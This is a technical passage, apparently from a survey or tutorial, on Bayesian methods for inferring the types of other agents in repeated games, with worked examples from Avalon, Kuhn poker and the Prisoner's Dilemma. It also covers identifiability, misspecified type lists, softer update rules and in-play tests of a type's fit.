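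With a joint prior, an observer can sometimes learn the type of an agent that has not acted. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Avalon, a board game in which players go on quests and hidden "Evil" players try to sabotage them. Two of the five players, Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve, are Evil. Each Evil player on a quest sabotages it with probability 0.7. A quest by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Each failed quest included at least one Evil player, so there is exactly one in each pair and Eve must be Good. The other four are each Evil with probability 0.5.

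Now suppose the learner drops the constraint and gives each player a separate prior of 0.4. The probability it assigns to being Evil rises to 0.65 for Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave and stays at 0.4 for Eve. These probabilities sum to 3, so the learner expects three Evil players in a game that has two. Rahimirad and colleagues report that the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did not identify Eve as Good. The paper's sample answer gives every player a probability of 0.5.

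The example also shows where the argument for separate beliefs stops applying. Players see only whether a quest failed, so Alice's and Bob's types become correlated even under an independent prior. After a failure, learning that Bob is Evil would make Alice a less likely culprit. Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, face the same problem in three-player Kuhn poker, which uses a four-card deck and keeps folded cards hidden. Two opponents cannot hold the same card, so the probability of what the learner sees does not split into one factor per opponent. They sample ten candidate strategies for each opponent and update the probabilities of all 100 combinations.

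Their agent came first among fourteen, including three exact equilibrium strategies. It won 0.048 chips per hand, against 0.037 for the runner-up. But the test doesn't show how much the joint table contributed. Before choosing a response, the agent averages the candidates into one strategy per opponent, which discards any correlation the table had recorded between the two opponents.

### Correlated types and types that react

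Agents can behave in a coordinated way without having correlated types. Suppose partner 1 alternates between A and B, and partner 2 opens with the opposite action and then copies partner 1's previous action. The two never choose the same action, as in the coin example. But both types are fixed, and the history determines each partner's next action. A learner with these types on its lists can keep separate beliefs about the partners and predict both perfectly.

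*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* defines action choices as independent if, given the history, the probability of a pair of actions is the product of their separate probabilities. Agents that observe and respond to each other can satisfy this. Types are correlated only if, given the history, one partner's action still carries information about the other's action in the same round. This requires the partners to share something the learner cannot see, such as a private coin, a conversation or a joint plan.

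When partners follow a hidden plan, the correlated posterior is necessary only if they keep changing the plan. If they settle on one plan before the game and stick to it, each has a fixed type, and separate beliefs are enough.

A learner that confuses the two cases makes worse forecasts. Suppose it faces the alternating partner and the copying partner with only "always A" and "always B" on its lists. The correlated posterior tends to 0.5 each for (A, B) and (B, A), so the learner correctly predicts that its partners' actions will differ but gives each of partner 1's actions a probability of 0.5, even though partner 1's next action is certain. When two agents' actions are correlated in the record, the designer should therefore check whether the previous round explains the pattern before switching to the correlated posterior.

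Most designers of type-based methods have assumed independence, as in 17 of the survey's 18 entries for these methods, including the entry for the papers that introduced HBA and the correlated posterior. The survey notes that in robot soccer, joint plans and communication have led researchers to model whole teams instead.

### Between independence and a full table

One compromise is to divide the agents into groups, keep a correlated posterior for each group, and multiply across groups. For ten agents in five pairs, this takes 20 beliefs instead of 1,024. Theorem 3 applies to each group separately, so under its conditions the beliefs converge to Υ if types in different groups are independent. If those types are not independent, the argument about p and q applies again, with groups in place of partners.

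Boyen and Koller study what happens when a learner forces its beliefs into this form although the groups do interact. They consider a hidden state that moves at random according to known probabilities and that the learner observes only indirectly. After every update, the learner replaces its joint belief with the product of its beliefs about the groups. Each replacement adds an error, and they worried that the errors would pile up. They prove that they don't if the state moves randomly enough. Their mixing rate γ is the smallest share of probability that the next-step distributions from any two states have in common. Each step shrinks the old error by a factor of at least 1 − γ, so if each replacement adds at most ε, the expected error never exceeds

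ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ

Error here means the KL divergence from the exact belief to the approximate one, averaged over what the learner might observe.

The bound is weak when the mixing rate γ is small. If ten agents each switch between two types with probability 0.05 per round, each agent alone has a mixing rate of 0.1, but the ten together have a rate of at most 0.00032, which makes the bound over 3,000ε. Boyen and Koller show that because the approximate belief is a product, the learner can use the single-agent rate, which reduces the bound to 10ε. The guarantee weakens quickly when agents influence one another's switching. If each agent's next type depends on two agents and each agent influences two, the usable rate is (0.1/2)² = 0.0025 and the bound is 400ε.

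For types that never change, γ is zero and the bound is infinite. The bound is also infinite for learning Υ when the game redraws types every round, because Υ itself does not change. The theorem is useful for agents that occasionally switch types at known rates. The designer must also choose the groups, and Boyen and Koller warn against splitting highly correlated variables. Splitting the two partners in the coin example would make ε as large as 0.69.

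Another option is to let each agent's type depend directly on only one other agent's, so that the dependencies form a tree. For ten agents with two types each, a tree needs 19 numbers, where independence needs 10 and the full table 1,023. The Chow-Liu algorithm, from 1968, finds the best tree by estimating the mutual information between every pair of agents and choosing the tree whose links have the largest total. Bhattacharyya, Price and Gayen (2020), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu*, calculate how many samples the algorithm needs to get within ε of the best tree. If the true distribution is a tree, the number grows roughly in proportion to n/ε, where n is the number of agents. Otherwise, any method needs a number that grows at least like n²/ε², so halving ε quadruples the data needed instead of doubling it.

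These samples are draws of the variables themselves. A learner gets such draws of the types only when every action reveals the type that produced it, as under the conditions of Theorem 3, so overlap remains an obstacle.

A tree can also miss a dependence completely. Suppose three partners are each "always A" or "always B", and the four profiles with an even number of As are equally likely. The types of any two partners determine the third's, but any two types are independent. Every pair therefore has zero mutual information, and the best tree is no better than three separate beliefs.

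Rahimirad and colleagues handle dependence of this kind with a factor graph, which represents a joint distribution as a product of small functions, each involving only some of the variables. One function is 1 if exactly two players are Evil and 0 otherwise, and the others estimate from the play so far how likely each player is to be Evil. The agent combines them by passing messages along the graph, which is exact on graphs without loops and approximate on others. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of players, from 4.6 seconds for six to 15.1 seconds for twenty.

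The agent also uses a language model to read and write the players' messages. Playing for Good, it won 60 of 80 games against teams of other AI agents, compared with 57 for DeepSeek-R1, which produced more than ten times as many output tokens. In the six-player version of Avalon used here, a Good player faces only ten possible pairs of Evil players, so a learner could instead list them all and apply Bayes' rule exactly.

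## Overlapping types: a posterior over the distribution itself

The sum and correlated posteriors keep a score for each type or profile, and overlap between types distorts those scores. When the game redraws types every round, the unknown is the type distribution Υ. The standard Bayesian approach is to put a prior on Υ and update it, which gives the distribution posterior.

Let v be a candidate for Υ, a list of non-negative weights v(θ) that add up to one. If v is correct, agent j plays each action with the average of the types' probabilities for it, weighted by v. The probability of the whole record is the product of these averages:

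L(H | v) = Π_τ Σ_θ v(θ) · π_j(H^τ, a^τ, θ)

Statisticians call this a mixture likelihood. The learner averages over types within each round and multiplies the averages across rounds. The result is the probability of the record given v, so the learner can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying it by the prior density of v and rescaling.

The usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to the product of v(θ)^(α−1) over all types θ. With α = 1, every list of weights is equally likely. A larger α favours even mixtures, and an α below 1 favours distributions close to a single type.

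### The example that defeats the sum posterior

Take the list "always A" and "coin", with a partner who is "always A" in every round, and let u be the weight on "always A". The partner plays A with probability (1 + u)/2, so after t rounds of A a uniform prior gives u a density proportional to (1 + u)^t. Its mean is

(t + 1)/(t + 2) × (2^(t+2) − 1)/(2^(t+1) − 1) − 1

After the first few rounds this is almost exactly t/(t + 2), which tends to 1.

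| Rounds, all A | Product posterior: belief in "always A" | Sum posterior: belief in "always A" | Distribution posterior: mean weight on "always A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.667 | 0.653 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.667 | 0.834 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.998 |

The distribution posterior converges more slowly than the product posterior because more possibilities must be ruled out. A hundred As in a row rule out a partner who is "coin" in every round, but a partner who is "coin" one round in fifty would produce them more than a third of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, the total log loss is 6.2 nats for the distribution posterior and 0.7 for the product posterior.

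A designer who does not know whether the partners' types are fixed or redrawn can hedge by putting half of the prior on the single types and half on the Dirichlet distribution. The learner then gives every record at least half the probability that either prior alone would give it, so its total log loss is at most ln 2 (about 0.7 nats) higher than it would be under the better of the two priors.

When a choice affects only the current round, the learner needs only the mean of this posterior. Ganzfried relies on an earlier theorem that the expected payoff against a distribution over strategies equals the payoff against the average strategy. With several partners, the learner must average over their joint behaviour to preserve the correlations. A learner that plans further ahead needs the full posterior because it has to work out how its beliefs would change.

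### Which weights the data can reveal

If the types ignore the history, their action probabilities form a matrix M with one column per type and one row per action. In a long game, the learner can find out only how often each action occurs, which is MΥ. The type weights Υ are therefore identifiable if no other weights produce the same frequencies.

Every Υ on a list is identifiable exactly when the columns of M are linearly independent, meaning that no type's action probabilities are a weighted combination of the other types', even with negative weights. If the columns are dependent, some non-zero vector d satisfies Md = 0. Each column sums to one, so the entries of d sum to zero. Adding a small multiple of d to the uniform distribution over types therefore gives a different distribution with the same action frequencies. If the columns are independent, different distributions always give different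 frequencies.

A list of types that ignore the history can therefore contain at most as many types as there are actions. "Always A", "always B" and "coin" are three types for two actions, so no update rule can tell an even draw of the first two from "coin". If the partner plays A half the time, a uniform prior leads to a distribution posterior that is uniform over weights for "coin" from 0 to 1, with a mean of 1/2. With α = 2 the mean is 2/5. More data do not reduce this dependence on the prior, although the forecast of A is correct under both priors.

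Even when the list has dependent columns, the data can sometimes determine Υ. For example, if the partner never plays B, only the weights (1, 0, 0) fit. A learner who knows that types are fixed can also tell "coin" from the other two types once it has seen one A and one B. Without that knowledge it could not, because a partner that switches between the other two types could also play both actions.

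A list of types can be linearly independent but nearly dependent, and the weights then take many rounds to estimate. Ganzfried's three rock-paper-scissors candidates have independent columns, so when an opponent draws evenly from them, a distribution posterior over the candidates converges to one third each, whereas the product posterior becomes certain of the first. But the first candidate is close to a mixture of the other two. Estimating its weight with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 8,900 rounds, compared with about 560 for the second candidate's weight. With "always A" and "coin" in equal shares, a standard error of 0.01 takes 7,500 rounds, three times as many as if every action revealed the type that produced it.

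If types react to the history, each recurring situation has its own matrix, and the learner can stack these matrices. Υ is identifiable if the stacked matrix has independent columns. With k actions and c recurring situations, the stack can have at most 1 + c(k − 1) independent columns. The five types that HBA used for the Prisoner's Dilemma at the London exhibition would need at least four recurring situations, such as the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

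Types may not be independent even if some of them react to the history. Suppose the list has "always A", "always B", a type that copies the learner's last move and a type that plays the opposite of that move. An even draw of the first two plays A half the time after any move by the learner, and so does an even draw of the last two.

The learner's own choices also determine which situations recur. If the partner is sometimes an unconditional cooperator and sometimes plays tit-for-tat, the two types behave identically as long as the learner cooperates. A single defection would reveal the partner's type if it were fixed. When the type is redrawn, each defection reveals only one draw from the distribution, so estimating an even split to within a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 defections.

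### Correlated types

For correlated types, the learner can again treat the other agents as one, using a weight for each profile and a matrix with a column for each profile and a row for each joint action. Each entry is a product of one probability per agent, as in the correlated posterior, so the matrix is the Kronecker product of the agents' own matrices. For two agents, the Kronecker product replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the second matrix.

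The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the ranks, so the joint matrix has independent columns exactly when every agent's matrix does. If the types ignore the history and each agent's odds are always identifiable, then any pattern of correlation between the agents is also identifiable, with no further condition on the types. If one agent's matrix has dependent columns, the joint distribution is not identifiable in general.

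In the example where a coin makes one partner "mostly A" and the other "mostly B", the correlated posterior barely favours the possible profiles over the impossible ones. The two pairs of unequal actions each occur in 34% of rounds, and the two pairs of equal actions in 16% each. Only weights of 0.5 on each possible profile and zero on the others produce these frequencies, and the distribution posterior converges to those weights.

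Overlap between types increases the amount of data the learner needs. If each type plays its favourite action with probability 0.8, seeing an agent's action gives a signal 0.6 times as strong as seeing its type directly. For agreement between two partners, the factor is 0.36, so measuring it takes nearly eight times as many rounds. For a pattern that involves ten agents at once, such as an even number of them always being "mostly A", the factor is 0.006 and the learner needs about 27,000 times as many rounds.

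### What the consistency theorems need

Statisticians call a posterior consistent if it concentrates on the true value as data accumulate. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that if the observations are independent and the parameter is identifiable, the posterior is consistent for all true values except a set with prior probability zero.

A Dirichlet prior gives probability zero to the event that Υ puts all its weight on one type, so Doob's theorem does not guarantee convergence for fixed types, including the partner in the table above.

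Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem gives two conditions under which the posterior converges to a particular truth. First, the prior must give positive probability to the candidates whose predictions are within ε of the true ones in KL divergence, for every ε > 0. Second, there must be statistical tests that separate the truth from all candidates at some distance from it, with error rates that tend to zero. With a finite list of types, independent columns and a Dirichlet prior, both conditions hold for every Υ, so the posterior converges even when one type has all the weight.

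Under the true distribution, the average log-likelihood per round is lower for a candidate v than for Υ by the KL divergence from MΥ to Mv. This divergence is positive for every v other than Υ, so the posterior probability of any region that excludes a neighbourhood of Υ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

Both theorems assume the observations are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption fails when types react to the history, or when the learner's own changing choices affect what it sees. Those cases need an argument that follows the actual path of play, and Ganzfried gives one for a related problem.

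### Computing the posterior

Multiplying out the mixture likelihood produces one term for every way of assigning types to rounds, about 10^30 terms for two types and 100 rounds. With two types, the learner can avoid this by storing the density at, say, a thousand values of u and multiplying each density by the probability of the latest action given that u. But with ten types, a grid in steps of 0.01 would have more than four trillion points.

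Expectation-maximisation (EM) finds the most probable weights. It starts from a guess v and divides each round among the types in proportion to v(θ) times the probability of the observed action under θ. The average shares become the new guess, and the process repeats until the weights settle. For the types "always A" and "coin", if every observed action is A, equal starting weights give "always A" a share of 2/3 after one pass, then 4/5, then 8/9, with the odds doubling each time.

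The sum posterior's final estimate is 2/3. One pass of EM from the prior averages the one-round posteriors, and the sum posterior is the same average with slightly different weights on the rounds. In this example, using the sum posterior amounts to stopping EM after one pass.

With a uniform prior, the log of the mixture likelihood is a concave function of the weights, so every local maximum is global, and EM converges to a maximum from any starting point that gives every type some weight. But the most probable weights can be a poor summary of a short record. After a single A, the most probable value of u is 1, while the posterior mean is 0.556. With α = 2, the most probable value is 0.58 after one A and 0.85 after ten.

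The learner can estimate the mean by sampling. It draws a type for each round using the same shares as EM, counts how often each type came up, adds α to each count, and draws new weights from the Dirichlet distribution with those parameters. Repeating these steps many times produces weights distributed according to the posterior. If the types ignore the history, the learner needs only the number of times each action occurred, so the work per repetition hardly grows with the length of the game.

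An approximation that needs less computation processes each round only once, adding the round's shares to the Dirichlet counts after each action. This takes about as much computation as the product posterior, but it converges more slowly than the exact posterior. After ten As it gives "always A" a weight of 0.73, where the exact mean is 0.83, and after a thousand it gives about 0.97 instead of 0.998.

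### The inverse of G

The sum posterior's totals, divided by the number of rounds, tend to GΥ, so multiplying these averages by the inverse of G recovers Υ in the limit. For "always A" and "coin", the inverse has the rows (2, −2) and (−2, 4). When the partner always plays A, the average likelihoods are 1 and 0.5, and multiplying them by the inverse gives (2 − 1, −2 + 2) = (1, 0).

The repair must use the raw averages, before the prior and the rescaling are applied, so it also removes the prior's permanent influence on the sum posterior. G equals M's transpose times M, so its inverse exists exactly when the columns of M are linearly independent, and the repaired averages are the least-squares fit of the weights to the observed action frequencies. For types that react to the history, the learner can use the average of G over the rounds played. The same step corrects the correlated posterior's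 table, using the Kronecker product of the agents' inverses.

The estimate is noisy in short games. If the partner is always "coin" and plays A in four of ten rounds, the average likelihoods are 0.4 and 0.5, and the repaired weights are −0.2 and 1.2. The learner then has to move them to the nearest valid weights. The noise is larger when the types are similar. If one type plays A with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.75, the inverse has entries as large as 272, and a chance deviation of 0.01 in the share of As moves the estimated weight by 0.2.

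### Learning the odds from many games

When agents keep their types for a whole game, each game contributes only one draw from the lottery, and the likelihood of the record of many games becomes

Π_i Σ_θ v(θ) · Π_τ π_j(H_i^τ, a_i^τ, θ)

where i runs over the games. The part inside the sum is the product posterior's likelihood for a single game.

Keeping each type fixed for a whole game relaxes the identifiability condition considerably, because the types' distributions need to be linearly independent only over whole games, not over single actions. With two rounds per game, "always A" produces AA, "always B" produces BB, and "coin" produces each of the four sequences a quarter of the time. These three distributions are linearly independent, so keeping types fixed for two rounds removes the ambiguity that no rule could resolve when types changed every round.

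Economists sometimes analyse Bayesian games in which players hold different priors about the odds yet play a Nash equilibrium. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine argue that learning of this kind justifies that combination only under quite restrictive assumptions, since players who learn one another's strategies from experience will usually learn the odds as well. Albrecht and colleagues cite another result from Dekel and colleagues, that without a common prior, learning can end in a self-confirming equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's beliefs fit everything that player observes but may be wrong about the rest.

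Experimental economists use the many-games likelihood to find out which strategies people follow. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) introduced this technique, called strategy frequency estimation. The researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that each person follows one of them but sometimes deviates by mistake. Maximum likelihood then estimates the share of people using each strategy and the rate of mistakes. Because of the mistakes, every strategy gives every action a positive probability. For example, a person whose strategy prescribes cooperation might cooperate with probability 0.9. The mixture likelihood still works with this much overlap, whereas the sum posterior would fail.

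*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) is a recent application, in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an AI partner. The candidate strategies were always defect, always cooperate, the grudger, tit-for-tat, a grudger that relents after two rounds, and win-stay lose-shift, which repeats a move that worked and otherwise switches. When players could communicate only before the game, an estimated 55.6% of the human players were grudgers. When they could communicate repeatedly, that share was 43.2 points lower, and an estimated 40.1% always cooperated.

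Five of these six strategies prescribe the same action until a player defects, so a match without a defection contains almost no evidence about which of the five a person was using. The estimated shift from grudgers to unconditional cooperators therefore depends on the matches in which somebody defected.

*Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2019) tested the accuracy of such estimates by having subjects specify complete strategies. Most of the chosen strategies were always defect, tit-for-tat or the grudger. Estimates based only on round-by-round choices recovered the chosen strategies fairly well, though only under certain conditions.

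*Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) tested the method on simulated groups of 32 subjects. The researchers set how many subjects followed each strategy. The table shows two of the three experimental treatments, with subjects following their strategies 90% of the time.

| Simulated strategy | True share | Mean estimate (s.d.), first treatment | Mean estimate (s.d.), second treatment |
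|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | 0.188 | 0.189 (0.015) | 0.180 (0.070) |
| Altruist | 0.281 | 0.281 (0.010) | 0.286 (0.043) |
| Conditional cooperator | 0.375 | 0.372 (0.019) | 0.378 (0.046) |
| Free rider | 0.156 | 0.158 (0.004) | 0.156 (0.001) |

The average estimates are close to the truth in both treatments, but a single experiment in the second could easily miss the first share by a third of its value. In one treatment, the simulations had a recovery problem that disappeared when the subjects made fewer mistakes. The standard deviations also leave out sampling error, because every simulated group contained exactly six equilibrium players. Estimating the share of such players in the wider population from a sample of 32 real people adds a further standard error of about 0.07.

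### When the types come to light

Overlap stops mattering if the learner eventually sees the types. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, study players who learn a joint type distribution under this assumption. In each round the game draws a new type profile, the players choose actions knowing only their own types, and then everyone sees the whole profile. The distribution belongs to a known family with an unknown parameter, and the players may have different priors over that parameter. They care only about the current round.

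Tao and Xu prove that the players' equilibrium strategies approach those they would use if they knew the distribution. They assume, based on earlier statistical work, that the posterior's mean squared error shrinks like t^(−c). If a small error in the parameter changes the conditional distribution of the rivals' types by at most a constant times the r-th power of that error, the strategies converge at the rate t^(−rc/2). In the regular case c and r are both 1, so the rate is t^(−1/2).

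In their illustration, two firms set prices between 1 and 3. Each firm's type is its unit cost, between 0.5 and 1.5. The two costs are correlated, and the firms have to learn their common mean, which is 1. One firm initially expects the mean to be about 0.65 and the other about 1.35. Across 200 simulations, the median squared error of the beliefs fell from about 0.07 after one round to 0.00008 after 500, and the largest pricing error fell from about 0.02 to 0.0008. Learning was easy in this test because the firms knew everything about the distribution except the mean.

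When a learner has a type of its own, as the firms in this example do, it matters how the learner uses its posterior. A firm can compute its expected loss under each candidate distribution and average the results using its posterior, or it can average the candidates into a single predictive distribution and condition that on its own cost. The second method also treats the firm's own cost as evidence about the mean, so a firm with an unusually low cost infers that its rival's cost is probably low too, expects a lower price from it, and lowers its own price. The gap between the two methods' prices fell from about 0.02 after one round to 0.00008 after 500. On the finest grid, the first method took 18 seconds to compute and the second took 1.4.

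### Partners with hidden cards

Ganzfried's estimator is for games such as poker, where folded cards stay hidden. It has the same mathematical form as the posterior over the distribution and avoids having too many types.

In Ganzfried's model, the opponent has one fixed, possibly random strategy. Ganzfried estimates the probability that this strategy gives to each sequence of the opponent's own actions. In two-player Kuhn poker, with a three-card deck and at most one bet per hand, the second player has 12 such sequences. The strategy could also be described as a lottery over deterministic strategies, but the second player has 64 of those, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the game. Many different lotteries also produce the same play, so their weights are not identifiable.

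The probability of any observation is then a weighted sum of these numbers. Suppose the learner bets with a King and the opponent folds. The opponent was equally likely to hold a Queen or a Jack, so the likelihood is the average of the probabilities of folding each. The logarithm of such a sum is concave, as in the mixture likelihood, so with a suitable Dirichlet-type prior, finding the most probable strategy is a convex optimisation problem. The approach extends to more than two players, but the problem is no longer convex because the opponents' probabilities multiply one another.

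Ganzfried proves that the posterior concentrates on the opponent's true strategy under two assumptions. First, the learner has a set of strategies that jointly identify the opponent, meaning that no two opponent strategies produce the same observations against all of them. Second, the learner keeps playing each strategy in that set in a positive share of hands in the long run. The proof follows the pattern described above, with the KL divergences weighted by how often the learner plays each strategy, and it allows the learner to adapt its play to what it has seen. Reaching every one of the opponent's decision points is not sufficient, because the learner can see a decision without finding out which card the opponent held.

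He tested the estimator in Kuhn poker for 3,000 hands against each of 100 opponents drawn at random from the prior. The competing methods maintained a product posterior over ten sampled strategies.

| Method | Expected profit per hand at the end |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 0.576 |
| Ganzfried's estimator | 0.573 |
| Ten samples, averaged by posterior probability | 0.557 |
| Ten samples, one drawn from the posterior | 0.547 |
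| Ten samples, the most probable one | 0.537 |
| Best equilibrium strategy | 0.173 |

The estimator overtook the sampling methods within the first hundred hands, and they hardly improved after a few hundred. The test favoured the estimator in one respect, because the opponents were drawn from the same prior that it used.

The learner in this experiment always played a best response to its current estimate. Ganzfried points out that this does not guarantee that it gathers the information his theorem requires. The score of 0.573 therefore shows that the estimates were good enough to act on, but not that they had converged everywhere.

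## Missing types, and types that change now and then

The guarantees so far require that the true types are on the learner's list and that they either stay fixed or change every round. If either condition fails, a learner with a product posterior can become almost certain of a type that predicts badly.

### Certain of the wrong type

In the game where the learner earns a point for matching its partner, suppose the partner plays A with probability 0.3 in every round. The learner's list has only two types, "mostly A", which plays A with probability 0.8, and "nearly always B", which plays A with probability 0.01. The learner begins with a belief of 0.5 in each and uses the product posterior. The table assumes that exactly 30% of the partner's actions are As.

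| Rounds | Belief in "mostly A" | Forecast of A | Learner plays | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.405 | B | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.875 | 0.702 | A | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.980 | 0.784 | A | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.9999 | 0.800 | A | 0.3 |

The learner starts with the better action but switches to the worse one as evidence accumulates. Each A multiplies the odds on "mostly A" by 80, because an A is very unlikely under "nearly always B", while each B divides them by only 4.95. One A therefore outweighs two Bs. After 100 rounds the odds on "mostly A" are about 300 million to 1, and the learner scores less than it would by tossing a coin.

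The statistician Robert Berk described this behaviour in 1966. If no hypothesis is true, the posterior concentrates on the ones closest to the truth in KL divergence. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short argument for two hypotheses. After t rounds, the belief in the first is approximately

1 / (1 + ρ · exp(−t · (K₂ − K₁)))

where ρ is the prior probability of the second divided by that of the first, and K₁ and K₂ are their divergences from the truth. In the example, K₁ is 0.58 for "mostly A" and K₂ is 0.78 for "nearly always B", so the belief in "mostly A" tends to one. Ganzfried's rock-paper-scissors opponent, who matched none of the three candidates, was a milder case.

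The learner can tell from the record of play that something is wrong. "Mostly A" predicts about 80 As in 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 4, but the partner played 30. The learner can also check its average log loss, which should settle near 0.50 nats per round if "mostly A" is right but is 1.19 here. The misfit doesn't appear in the posterior because rescaling keeps only the ratios between types. *RecBayes* has the same problem. It replaces hand-built likelihoods with a trained classifier whose probabilities over the known teams always add up to one, so it also represents a new team as a mixture of known ones.

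A posterior over Υ predicts this partner better. It converges to a weight of 0.37 on "mostly A", which gives the correct forecast of 0.3 although neither type is right. This works whenever the missing type behaves like an average of the listed ones. It fails for a partner who alternates strictly between A and B, because the learner forecasts A with probability 0.5 in every round.

### The closest type depends on the learner's play

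In Berk's setting, the data don't depend on what the learner does. In a game, the learner's actions affect what it observes, and therefore which type on the list is closest. Esponda and Pouzo weight the KL divergence by how often the learner takes each action. They define a Berk-Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which each player responds optimally to beliefs that put all their probability on the closest types, given how everyone plays. If play converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

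The closest hypothesis can predict the observed play almost perfectly and still lead the learner to earn far less than it could. Suppose the partner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma plays tit-for-tat, but both types on the list ignore the history, one cooperating with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. Defecting is the best response to either. The learner defects, the partner copies it, and the learner becomes certain that it faces the second type. From then on its forecasts are almost exactly right, so it sees no evidence against its belief. It earns 0 points per round, although it would earn 3 by cooperating.

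In other cases no fixed choice is stable. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high one 20. The monopolist believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but considers only lines that are too flat. After charging 2 for a long time, it fits a line that predicts sales of 10 and a revenue of 100 at the high price, so it wants to raise the price. After charging 10 for a long time, it fits a line that predicts a revenue of at least 53 at the low price, so it wants to cut the price again. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 in 35 of every 36 periods and believes that either price brings in 66.67.

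*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) reports that several later models of learning with a wrong list also have Berk-Nash equilibria, or a subset of them, as their stable outcomes. Esponda and Pouzo stress that persistent experimentation can solve the problem when the truth is on the list, but not when it is missing. In the tit-for-tat example, experimentation would produce forecast errors, which help only if the learner checks for them.

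### Softer updates

If a type gives probability zero to something the partner then does, Bayes' rule removes it for good, even if it predicted the previous hundred actions correctly. This worried Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly* (2016), whose agent PLASTIC reuses models of past teammates for new ones that may resemble them only roughly. PLASTIC uses polynomial weights, a rule from the theory of regret minimisation. It multiplies each type's weight by

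1 − η · (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the type gave to the observed action and η is at most 0.5. With η = 0.5, one surprise can at most halve a type's weight. A type that has predicted ten actions with certainty is ahead of "coin" by about 18 to 1, and after one complete miss it is still ahead by 12 to 1.

Against the partner who plays A with probability 0.3, a learner using this rule becomes certain that the partner's type is "nearly always B". The learner plays B and earns 0.7 points a round, though it now forecasts A with probability 0.01 instead of 0.3.

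The rule is ordinary Bayesian updating on blurred copies of the types. The factors for a type's possible actions add up to the same total for every type, so dividing by that total turns them into probabilities. With two actions and η = 0.5, the blurred copy follows the original type a third of the time and otherwise picks either action with equal probability. The posterior concentrates on the type whose blurred copy is closest to the partner.

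Polynomial weights can converge to a false type even when the true one is on the list. Suppose the partner is "mostly A", playing A with probability 0.80, and the list also contains "always A". The blurred copies of these two types play A with probability 0.60 and 0.67 respectively, so the copy of "always A" is closer to the partner's behaviour. The learner becomes certain of "always A", reaching odds of 99 to 1 after about 96 rounds, although the partner plays B one round in five. Barrett and colleagues state that polynomial weights converge to the true model if it is on the list. That holds for deterministic types but not for types that randomise.

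A designer can get most of the benefit with less blur by adding random errors to every type on the list. If each type chooses at random in 10% of rounds, the product posterior picks "nearly always B" in the first example and "mostly A" in the second. The designer has to guess the error rate, but the guess is at least a claim about the partner that they can check against the data.

Tempering, which raises every probability to a power below one before multiplying, is less useful here. It shrinks all the log odds by the same factor, so the posterior moves toward the same type, but more slowly. With a power of 0.35, the learner in the first example needs 67 rounds instead of 24 to reach odds of 99 to 1 on "mostly A". A probability of zero also stays zero whatever the power.

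PLASTIC did well with unfamiliar teammates in tests with more than 40 teams on a pursuit task and seven in simulated robot soccer. These tests don't isolate the effect of the update rule. Barrett and colleagues cite only informal tests for the comparison with Bayes' rule, and those favoured PLASTIC's softer update.

### Adding a type that learns

The designer can also put a learning algorithm on the list. The simplest one forecasts A with probability (1 + number of As) / (2 + number of rounds). If the designer adds it to the list in the first example, with equal priors, the product posterior gives it a belief of 0.99 after three As in ten rounds, and its next forecast of A is 0.33. The fixed types lose a constant amount of log likelihood per round relative to the truth, while the learning type's total loss grows only like half the logarithm of the number of rounds, so its likelihood soon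 exceeds theirs.

The added type must be able to express the pattern. Counting how often each action occurs doesn't help against the partner who alternates. A type that keeps separate counts for rounds after an A and rounds after a B beats "coin" by nearly 4,800 to 1 after 20 rounds, and it assigns probability 0.91 to the correct next action.

Albrecht and colleagues recommend including such models in the list for each of the other agents. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used a variant of case-based reasoning, which predicts from similar past situations, and Barrett's group used a tree-based classifier. *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes work by Barrett's group in which the agent used a Bayesian method to combine a database of known behaviours with a learned model. This agent generally did better than agents that copied their teammates.

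Such a type can learn only from what the learner sees. If the learner always defected against tit-for-tat, for example, its added model would learn only that the partner defects after defection.

### Testing a type during play

A posterior only ranks types against one another, so a learner needs a separate test to check whether its most probable type fits at all. Earlier agents compared a model's predicted action frequencies with the partner's actual frequencies over a window of recent actions, which is hard to do if the predicted probabilities change from round to round. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019), propose a test that works for any type. The learner can apply it to one type on the list or to its overall forecast, because the posterior-weighted average of the types is itself a type.

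The test compares the partner's record with records that the hypothesised type would have produced:

1. For every past round, the learner draws an action from the probabilities that the type gave at that point. This makes one artificial record.
2. It scores the real record and the artificial one after each round, and averages the differences.
3. It draws N more artificial records and compares each with the first in the same way, which shows how large the average difference usually is if the hypothesis is true.
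4. It fits a curve to these N values and rejects the type if the real value falls where the curve is below 1% of its peak.

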